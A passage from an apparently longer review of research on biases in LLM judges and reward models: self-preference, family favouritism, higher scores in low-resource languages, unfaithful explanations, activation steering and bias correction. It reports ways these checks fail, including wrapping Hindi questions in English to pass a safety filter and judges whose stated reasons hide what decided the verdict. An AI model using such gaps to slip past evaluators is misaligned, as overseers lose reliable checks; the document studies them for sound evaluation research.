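Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores for this purpose. Nine LLMs from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families responded to 596 prompts, and the same nine models scored the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and correctness. Three trained human raters scored each answer with the same rubric. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

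judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ + λ

The term γ applies only to the judge's own answers, and λ only to answers from other models in its family. The slope β measures how closely the judge's scores follow people's. In the paper's example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people give two answers a score of 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

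The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, and the effects were small, around 0.02, but they could change the order of two closely matched models.

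Length doesn't explain these results. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores, so the judges rewarded length about as much as people did.

The human scores are noisy, however. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, partly because most answers got high marks. If the human scores miss some real differences in quality, a judge that writes unusually good answers will seem to favour itself. A separate term in the regression for each model that wrote answers could have reduced this problem by cancelling any quality that all nine judges recognise, as in the two-by-two example. Spiliopoulou and colleagues instead repeated the analysis with scores from LLM judges in place of the human ones and found a similar pattern. They also used 90 per cent intervals, so about one of the nine self-preference results would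 look significant by chance alone.

### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 2,000 answers for $78. They estimate that human scoring would have cost at least $5,000. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The 20 models that had written the answers then judged such pairs, each in both orders.

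The researchers measured each judge's self-preference as the percentage of pairs in which it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus a baseline. For the baseline, they took pairs written by other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 per cent, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, so its self-preference was −22.9 points. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a self-preference close to zero.

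The baseline can't also remove a judge's general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. By their definition, every pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that prefers bullet points will choose the bulleted target and reject the plain one, so the baseline equals half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge prefers. None of the 20 baselines is above 43.4 per cent, which fits this reading. The score therefore corrects for verdicts that change with the order, but a model that writes in the style it prefers will still seem to favour itself.

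Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's self-preference and the quality of its answers, although their introduction says stronger models often have a larger self-preference. They also tested how often each judge recognised the better of two answers when the answers' scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Across the 20 models, the correlation between this ability and self-preference is about 0.17, which could easily be chance. Of the 13 models that were right at least 80 per cent of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three were in between. A capable judge may therefore favour its own answers or those of other models, so a developer has to measure its self-preference.

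Some of the figures for individual models look doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking recognised the clearly better answer only 55 and 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Such strong models would be expected to do better, and they may have had trouble with the prompt, which required a one-letter reply. The scores also depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini rated as equally good. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude would be right to choose the alternatives.

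Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference in four strongly biased judges by having them pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won a majority of these criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5 per cent. LongCat's fell by 69.9 per cent, so the average reduction for the other three judges was much smaller.

### Preference for the same model family

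A judge can favour other models from its own family even when it never sees its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models from 2024. One judge from each family compared the four families' answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw all six pairs of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts in total. The table shows the average share of comparisons that each family won, counting a verdict that changed with the order as half a win.

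| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and the average is 6.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

The table compares different judges on the same family's answers, because comparing one judge's ratings across families gives a misleading result. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0 per cent and the other families 46.0 on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7 per cent and the others 50.1, so it appears unbiased. But every judge rated Qwen's answers relatively highly, and most rated Yi's poorly. When judges are compared on the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges show the same level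 of preference for their own families.

Awuni and colleagues also estimated a family coefficient, the amount that a shared family adds to the log-odds of winning. It was 0.27 without controls and 0.30 with controls for quality, length, similarity of style and other features. A coefficient of 0.30 raises an even chance of winning to 57 per cent. For the 248 pairs with human verdicts, adding those verdicts to the regression changed the coefficient only from 0.37 to 0.38, so quality probably does not explain the family effect. The human control is weak, however, because the two raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they saw and the analysis excluded the rest.

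The study left out a fifth model family, a third human rater and six prompts. Falcon 40B declared a tie in 88.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with about 3 per cent for the other judges, and its own answers almost never won. The third rater gave nearly the same confidence every time, wrote no notes and hardly agreed with the other two. The six prompts each had at least one answer that was too short or too poor. The researchers had set the exclusion criteria in advance, so they did not choose what to exclude to get a particular result, but the finding covers only four families of working judges.

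The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The judges changed their verdict in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8 per cent. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate above 50 per cent, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The Gemma judge's verdicts must therefore have depended on the order. A reversed verdict counts as half a win for each side, so it adds nothing to the measured family preference. The preference was 21.1 points on the pairs with consistent verdicts, but these are a selected group with many more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma. Leaving out the Qwen judge lowered the main estimate from 6.7 points to 3.7.

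### Does familiar text win?

One possible reason for family preference is that judges favour text they can easily predict. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability using the probability that the judge assigned to each successive token in the first 400 characters of an answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25.

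When the researchers added this measure to their regression, the family coefficient fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116. The remaining coefficient was still significant, and would raise the chance of winning from 50 to about 53 per cent.

We cannot conclude that predictability causes 61 per cent of family preference. Models from one family probably share training data, which could make their answers both more predictable and more appealing to a judge from that family. Adding any strong predictor to a logistic regression can also change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Awuni and colleagues point out that a proper test would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

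### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can count how often a judge is right when it prefers its own answer. Suppose a judge compares its solutions to 300 maths problems with another model's, and exactly one of the two solutions to each problem is right. The judge's solution is right on 200 problems and wrong on 100. The judge chooses its own solution on 190 of the 200 and on 30 of the 100.

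The judge chose itself 220 times, or 73 per cent of the time. Most of this is deserved, because a perfect judge would have chosen the same model 200 times. The undeserved part comes from the judge's errors, since it accepted 30 per cent of its own wrong solutions but only 5 per cent of the other model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, a 2025 study by Wei-Lin Chen and others cited by Awuni and colleagues, used checkable tasks in this way and found that some self-preference reflects better answers.

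Even the undeserved part of a judge's preference for its own answers may come from repeating its own mistake rather than from favouritism, as Roytburg and colleagues objected. A reader commenting on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that this happens because a judge works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is judging. The same can happen when the judge and the author are different models. The Decoder describes a measure of how similar two models' errors are, and reports that judges tend to favour models whose errors resemble their own.

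A second judge that failed the same 100 problems can help show whether the first judge prefers its own work. If the second judge also accepts 30 per cent of the first judge's wrong solutions, the first has no special preference for them. If it accepts only 10 per cent, the other 20 points need an explanation besides inability to solve the problems, such as style. The distinction matters for correcting the bias, since hiding an author's style won't help a judge that can't solve the problem. It matters less for choosing a judge, because the wrong solutions get through in both cases.

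"Play Favorites" found that the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a larger self-preference on logical correctness than on other qualities. This fits the explanation that judges favor their own answers because they repeat the mistakes in them, since a judge would repeat its own mistake most directly when assessing correctness.

### Readers and judges on the same stories

Most writing has no checkable answer, so researchers compare the judges with people instead. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) did this with 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair was by a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the other was by an ordinary model from the same developer. Seven students of English and psychology chose between the stories without knowing which models wrote them. The LLM judge scored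 every story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average counted as its choice.

| Reasoning model and its rival | Readers chose the reasoning model | LLM judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort), GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort), GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

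The gap of 43 points exaggerates the difference in taste. Two readers made the same overall choice 51.9 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. When readers disagree this much, their combined rate will be close to 50 per cent even if each has strong preferences. The judge applied one set of standards to all the stories, so even a modest preference could decide nearly every pair. It scored the reasoning models 0.41 points higher on average.

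Still, disagreement among readers can't fully explain the gap between them and the judge. The judge chose DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, while the readers slightly preferred the other DeepSeek model. The 95 per cent interval for the rate at which readers chose DeepSeek-R1 runs from 27 to 57 per cent, far below the judge's rate. Sentence length may be part of the explanation. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, so the judge must have responded to something else as well.

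Familiarity is an unlikely explanation. The judge used Llama and Qwen models, so it wasn't scoring stories from its own model families. The reasoning models' stories were also less predictable to one of those models, Llama 3.1 70B, than the other stories were.

The researchers had validated the judge before using it. They took 97 older stories, drew examples for the judge's prompt from a fifth of them, and tested the judge on the rest. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with people's average ratings, higher than those of any single model they tried. Those stories varied widely in quality, from good human writing to the output of weak models. The new stories were much closer in quality, and the validation did not predict how the judge would score them. Judges can also differ from people in other ways, as they did over figures and tool calls on DSArena.

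### A model's own work against a person's

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

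This is a more serious error than favouring one of two equally good answers, because it could lead a company to replace good work with worse. The cause may be self-preference, or the model may prefer anything that reads like AI writing, including other models' work. A crossed panel could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model chooses its own report over a person's 80 per cent of the time, and another model's equally good report over the same person's 75 per cent of the time. Most of its preference would then be for AI writing in general.

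The Center for AI Safety has also compared AI and human work, on freelance jobs such as designing a bathroom. It built an LLM judge that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would, but its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that human judges remain necessary. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive but misleading picture of the bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed.

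### The same answer in 23 languages

Comparing judges with people requires human verdicts, which may themselves be biased. Comparing a judge's scores across translations can test for bias without human verdicts, because an answer should get the same score in every language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges and four reward models score a standard set of prompts and answers in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages.

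The scores differed significantly between languages for all eight evaluators. LLM judges gave the highest-scoring languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, about half a point more on a five-point scale than low-scoring ones such as Italian and French. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's amount of web text and its scores was −0.81. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and a Qwen3 model, showed the same pattern.

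A pairwise test would miss a bias towards one language, because both answers in a pair are in the same language and get the same bonus. On a set of safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer in 93 per cent of English pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian pairs. But with one pass mark for all languages, 23 per cent of the English answers passed, compared with 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. If a company used such a model as a safety filter, harmful answers would get through more easily in Ukrainian than in English.

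A separate pass mark for each language would help, but people could get around it by mixing languages. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi questions in English text, a language detector labelled 44 per cent of the mixed texts as English. The pass rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent because the English pass mark was lower.

*MM-Eval* (2024), an older benchmark, also found that bad answers in less common languages scored too high, but that good answers scored too low, so scores moved towards the middle. The two studies agree about bad answers, which are the ones a filter is supposed to stop.

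The language results also complicate the idea that judges prefer predictable text. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators gave higher scores in languages where they were less certain about the text. Controlling for this uncertainty did not remove the whole difference between languages. Within a single language, the relation between predictability and scores varied with the model and the type of question. Predictability may therefore help explain why a judge favours its own model family in English, even if judges do not prefer predictable text in general.

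### Judges with different characters

Two judges from the same model family can still differ. Developers now train their models to have a particular character, meaning a set of dispositions and values. In a small study, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character affected the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of the model that wrote a story when it came from their own family.

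The first result resembles the leniency in the two-by-two example, which affects scores without favouring anyone. It still matters when a company updates its judge, because a new version with a different character may give higher or lower scores to answers that are no better or worse, and then old and new scores can't be compared. The small family effect is roughly in line with the 3 to 8 points in "Who Judges Matters", but stories are only one kind of text.

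### Does a panel cure bias?

When no human scores are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from different model families, which they say minimises systematic bias. This is good advice for reducing family preference. If the panel has one judge from each of the four families that Awuni and colleagues tested, each family has one favourable judge in four. In the panel's average, Gemma's advantage shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.1 and Llama's from 3.4 to 0.9, so Gemma's advantage is only about 1.2 points larger than Llama's. A fifth family without a judge on the panel would get no advantage.

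The choice of judges can still affect the result. In "Who Judges Matters", panels in which one judge came from the same model family as a candidate gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Family preference does not explain all of these differences, since any change of judges will alter some close decisions. Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how results change with the panel's composition.

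A panel also reduces errors that the judges make independently. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. In practice, judges often make the same errors. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth only two. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli whose title, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, describes just such a panel.

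Taking a majority vote can't remove a preference that all the judges share, and it can make the result worse. Suppose the worse answer in each pair has attractive formatting, which leads each of five judges to pick the better answer only 40 per cent of the time. If their remaining errors are independent, the majority will pick the better answer just 32 per cent of the time, because the vote removes some of the random variation that occasionally led a judge to the right answer.

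In the story study, for example, the judge combined five configurations of Llama and Qwen models, each of which preferred the reasoning models in 87 to 99 per cent of the comparisons without a tie. A majority vote among the five would have preserved that preference, and their near-unanimous agreement would have looked like strong evidence that the stories were better.

Averaging wouldn't remove the language bias either. The eight evaluators in that study gave each language somewhat different scores, and averaging would smooth out some of those differences. But they largely agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest, so the average would still favour Hindi over Italian. Adding a ninth judge with the same tendency wouldn't reveal the bias. The researchers could detect it because they scored translations of the same answers, which they knew in advance should get equal scores.

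## Judges' stated reasons and internal activations

The tests described so far compare verdicts with one another. An LLM judge can also explain its verdict, and if its developer has published the model's weights, researchers can inspect the calculations that produced it. Either might reveal a bias that would otherwise take hundreds of rewritten answers to find.

### Do explanations give the real reason?

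An explanation is faithful if it names what decided the verdict. People's explanations are often unfaithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) recounts that people give convincing reasons even for choices that someone has secretly manipulated. LLM judges swayed by a source or date label seldom mention the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found this for most of the six judges it tested.

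Researchers cannot directly observe whether a judge's stated reason caused its verdict, so Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use a weaker test in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They keep two summaries of a document fixed, change the labels above them, and record whether the verdict or the explanation changes. If the explanation changes with the labels but the verdict stays the same, the judge probably made up at least one of its reasons after reaching the verdict.

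The tests covered five small open models, with 1,000 comparisons for each. In most of the tests, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

Where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. These values seem too high, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula, and these explanations concern the same two summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also measured. Even then, a judge may have reworded its explanation without changing its reason.

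They also measured how often an explanation resembled a description of the side the label favoured more than a description of the other side. The rate was about 43 per cent for Mistral, 25 to 35 per cent for Llama and at most 10 per cent for the other three. Random matching would give 50 per cent, and there is no figure for explanations written without labels, so these rates are hard to interpret. The other studies, in which explanations did not mention the labels, are better evidence that explanations leave out real causes.

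The verdicts themselves need a second look too. The table shows how often each judge chose the first summary under an ordinary prompt.

| Judge | No labels | First labelled "LLM", second "traditional program" | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

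The judges still mostly chose the first summary when the labels were swapped. If they had trusted LLMs more than traditional programs, the swap would have moved their choices to the second. Which summary had which label made a difference of 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the rest, so most of the shift came from simply having labels.

Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that makes the judge collect evidence before it forms a preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations. It can't edit these notes later and must base its scores on them alone. With this prompt, the judges declared a tie in 82 to 94 per cent of comparisons, regardless of the labels. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would have been right every time, so the prompt still needs a test on summaries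 that differ in quality.

### Asking a judge to correct itself

A judge that doesn't mention its bias unprompted may be able to find it when asked. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. In one method, the judge read a warning about a particular bias before deciding. In the other, it decided, wrote a critique of its verdict, then decided again. The tests covered seven biases, including those towards long answers, majority opinion and confident wording.

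Self-critique improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 points. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's consistency when the answer order changed, which fell from 80.0 to 78.2 per cent.

In the test with invented citations, Claude chose the right answer in 78.8 per cent of cases under an ordinary prompt, 84.4 per cent after self-critique and 90.6 per cent with an advance warning. Self-critique corrected 28 of the 106 errors made under the ordinary prompt, and the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure of self-critique, Claude identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

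These gains may not carry over to ordinary judging. In the tests of citations, confidence and formatting, the suspect feature is always in the wrong answer, so a judge that marked down every citation would score well on the citation test. Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges already penalise citations added to the better answer. A fair test of the warning would also include correct answers with genuine citations.

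Both methods name the bias in advance. To test whether that matters, the researchers had Claude look for "any systematic bias" instead. Averaged over the seven biases, this general critique achieved a little more than half of the improvement (1.8 points compared with 3.1), though the researchers describe it as nearly as effective. It worked well for position and emotional tone but did little for length. Part of any gain may come from looking at the answers twice. Asking Claude to recheck its verdict, without mentioning bias, would measure that part.

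### Activations and directions

When an LLM reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, usually several thousand. These numbers are the model's activations. A direction is a pattern of change across the whole list. If the activations for long answers differ consistently from those for short answers, that difference is a length direction.

Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an activation h is (3, 1) and a length direction v is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of "length" in the activation is

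h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

Researchers can add to this amount, which they call steering, or remove it:

steering: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), which has a component of 4.6 along the length direction. Removal gives (1.44, −1.08), which has a component of zero. The model then continues its calculation from the altered activations, and the researchers check whether its verdict changes. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations without altering them.

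### Creating and undoing a bias from inside

*Inside the Unfair Judge* used steering to study scoring bias. The researchers first had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without irrelevant cues. Unfavourable cues lowered the scores by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average. Favourable cues had little effect overall, and some lowered the scores. Llama 3.1 8B gave lower scores both when told that 87 per cent of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful and when told that 92 per cent had found it helpful.

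The team examined three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. To find the direction in activation space that corresponds to a cue, they took pairs of inputs in which the cue had clearly changed the score and subtracted the activation without the cue from the activation with it. One estimate of the direction is the average of these differences, and another is the direction that best separates activations with the cue from those without it. The two kinds of estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means identical directions. Unrelated directions would have a similarity near zero in so many dimensions, so the estimates are clearly related, but they are still more than 45 degrees apart.

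Adding the direction to the activations for clean answers reproduced the biased scores. Subtracting it from the activations for answers with a cue brought the scores back close to normal. Random directions of the same strength had at most a tenth of the effect, so the result isn't just due to disturbing the model. A direction for a different type of bias had less than half the effect of the matching one, but about three to four times the effect of a random one. The biases therefore partly overlap inside the model.

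Steering shows that a direction in the judge's activations can produce the bias. The researchers claim only this, because the judge may normally arrive at the same scores in another way.

A simple predictor based on the bias directions can also flag individual verdicts without a rewritten answer for comparison. It estimated whether a cue had lowered the score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, its AUC was 0.82 (0.5 is chance), compared with about 0.63 for an LLM that read only the text. This comparison favours the predictor because it had learned from the judge's past scores, while the LLM had no examples. The new benchmarks also contained the same seven kinds of cue as the training data, so the test doesn't show whether the predictor can detect new biases.

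### Better verdicts from the same activations

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open models to find out whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict has the information for the right one. On the hard part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is more attractive, 50 judges agreed with the human labels in 45.6 per cent of cases. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed in 84.6 per cent.

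Much of that gain comes from answer length. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right in 79.9 per cent of cases, because the benchmark's misleading answers tend to be long. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contain information about quality that is not reflected in the verdicts, but less than the first figure suggests.

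They also altered the activations of 41 judges. Position bias depended partly on a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced position bias on others by 51 per cent, which is good evidence that the method generalises.

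Removing a length direction changed the judge's measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but did not improve its agreement with the human labels.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a judge's activations contain certain information, that changing the activations can change the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two but do not settle the third. The earliest layer at which they could change a judge's verdict did not predict how much that judge's probe would gain.

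Probes also do not always help. Across eight benchmarks, the gain tended to be larger where length alone was a better predictor of the human labels (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe did slightly worse than averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders. It gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time. A probe trained on other judges and applied to a new one gained 8 points on LLMBar but lost 1 and 3 points on two other benchmarks. Because the probe learns from human labels, it will learn any preference bias the human raters have.

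### Which biases yield to a simple correction?

Reward models output scores without explanations, so researchers can study them only through their scores and activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For the simpler biases, they averaged the activations for each of two contrasting sets of answers, such as long and short ones, and used the formula above to remove the difference between the averages.

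| Bias | Without correction | With linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favours wordy correct answers; several newer ones penalise them | Much smaller |
| Overconfidence | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average if the correct answer sounds unsure | Smaller in all five models |
| Position | Preferences among answer positions vary by 2 to 28% | Smaller in three models |
| Sycophancy | Models side with a user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases | Falls only at a cost, such as less agreement with users who are right |
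| Model-specific style | Rewards are weakly correlated with similarity to particular models' writing | Expected to resist |

The length test used school maths problems, each with a short wrong answer, a short correct answer and a wordy version of the correct answer. Both kinds of short answer averaged under 200 words, and the wordy version averaged 477. Several newer reward models sometimes scored the short wrong answer higher than the long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to prevent a preference for length, which apparently created a bias against it.

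The sycophancy figures include only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer doesn't explain its errors. A linear correction fails here because agreeing with the user is often right, and the activations don't separate helpful agreement from harmful agreement. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports a similar problem with self-preference. Three of its four steering directions reversed 97 per cent of a judge's biased choices of its own answers, but steering also reversed many choices where the judge's own answer was better.

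For style, the average correlation was only about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too entangled with content for one direction to capture it.

Combining all three corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1 to 69.3 per cent on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues call this no worse than before, but their lenient standard would have allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard.

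How much of a direction to remove also depends on the reward model, so a developer can't assume that a setting that suits one will suit another. In a separate test, the reward models rated correct answers that ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. For one Skywork model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the preferred confidence level and the model's own accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged.

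### A corrected bias can return in another form

A reward model that looks fair on a fixed set of answers may still train a biased chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

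Their explanation is that a chatbot that must be brief leaves out expressions of doubt, and the reward model scores the resulting confident answer higher. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which might account for some of the lost accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training leads the chatbot to write new answers that aren't in the test set. Developers therefore have to examine what the corrected reward model selects or teaches, and measure other features, such as confidence and sycophancy, as well as the corrected one. None of the 30 published works on corrections that the team reviewed reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved. When the team retested the linear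 length correction by having five reward models choose among many answers, it improved the results for four models and worsened them for the fifth.

### Closed models and unnamed biases

Methods that read or alter activations need access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are among the most common judges. For these models, outsiders have to rely on verdicts, explanations and prompts. Results from open models may not apply to these judges, since even the three models in *Inside the Unfair Judge* needed separate directions.

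Researchers also have to know which biases to look for. *SteerRM* (2026) finds formatting features inside reward models without retraining them, but it starts from pairs of answers that differ in format. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns several features at once, such as length, sycophancy and confidence, from a predefined list. A reward model trained on the Community Alignment data, for example, could learn to mark down advice about sustainability and still pass every test in this section. Nobody would have thought to build a sustainability direction before a search of the recorded choices revealed the preference.

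## Preferences for novel or familiar work in research review

Researchers can add headings to an answer, or change the name above it, without changing its content. They can't make a research method more novel this way, because they would have to replace it with another method, which may also work better or worse. If a reviewer's score then changes, either the novelty or the quality could be the reason.

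Novelty is also often a legitimate reason for a high score. The journal *Nature* selects papers partly for results that seem novel, and a reviewer who follows that criterion isn't biased. It may take years to learn whether a new approach deserved its score, so the score can rarely be checked at the time of the review.

### New methods, new words and claims to be new

Suppose three teams write proposals for forecasting hospital admissions. The first has developed a new kind of neural network. The second fits an ordinary regression but calls it "adaptive demand-field estimation". The third fits the same regression, calls it a regression, and claims that nobody has done this before. A reviewer might give all three high marks for novelty, although only the neural network is a new method.

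Researchers can test how reviewers respond to wording and claims by rewriting a paper while keeping its method the same. For example, a "new" label alone shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on identical texts. To test how reviewers respond to the novelty of the method itself, researchers have to compare different pieces of work, measure how novel each one is and control for quality.

### Randomly assigned grant proposals

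*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied preferences for novel or familiar work in a real grant competition. A US medical school received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists and gave each of them 15 randomly chosen proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact on disease care, patients or research from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who the other evaluators were.

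A librarian tagged each proposal with keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life sciences publications. For example, a proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 11 of them were new, its share would be one sixth. The researchers then ranked the proposals by this share.

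With other features held equal, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), a gap of about one standard deviation of the scores. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, scores rose with novelty.

Random assignment ensures that harsh evaluators didn't get more of the novel proposals, but the novel proposals may still have been worse, so it doesn't show that novelty caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel ideas may have lower expected results. They controlled for topic, the author's publications and citations, and features such as the number of references, but had these data for only 689 scores. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, so the estimate is probably less secure than one would expect from that many scores.

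The experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of evaluators' own expertise because proposals were randomly assigned. Evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own field about one point lower than the most distant ones, perhaps because specialists notice more problems. They therefore gave lower scores both to ideas that were new to the literature and to ideas they knew well. A study that tested only whether reviewers prefer "familiar" work could mix up these two effects and find no preference.

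### Acceptance at 49 journals

In journal review, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern, which they report in *Is novel research worth doing?* They analysed about 27,000 papers submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences. Their measure of novelty uses the journals that a paper cites. For each pair of cited journals, they compared how often the literature cites the two together with how often this would happen if citations were random:

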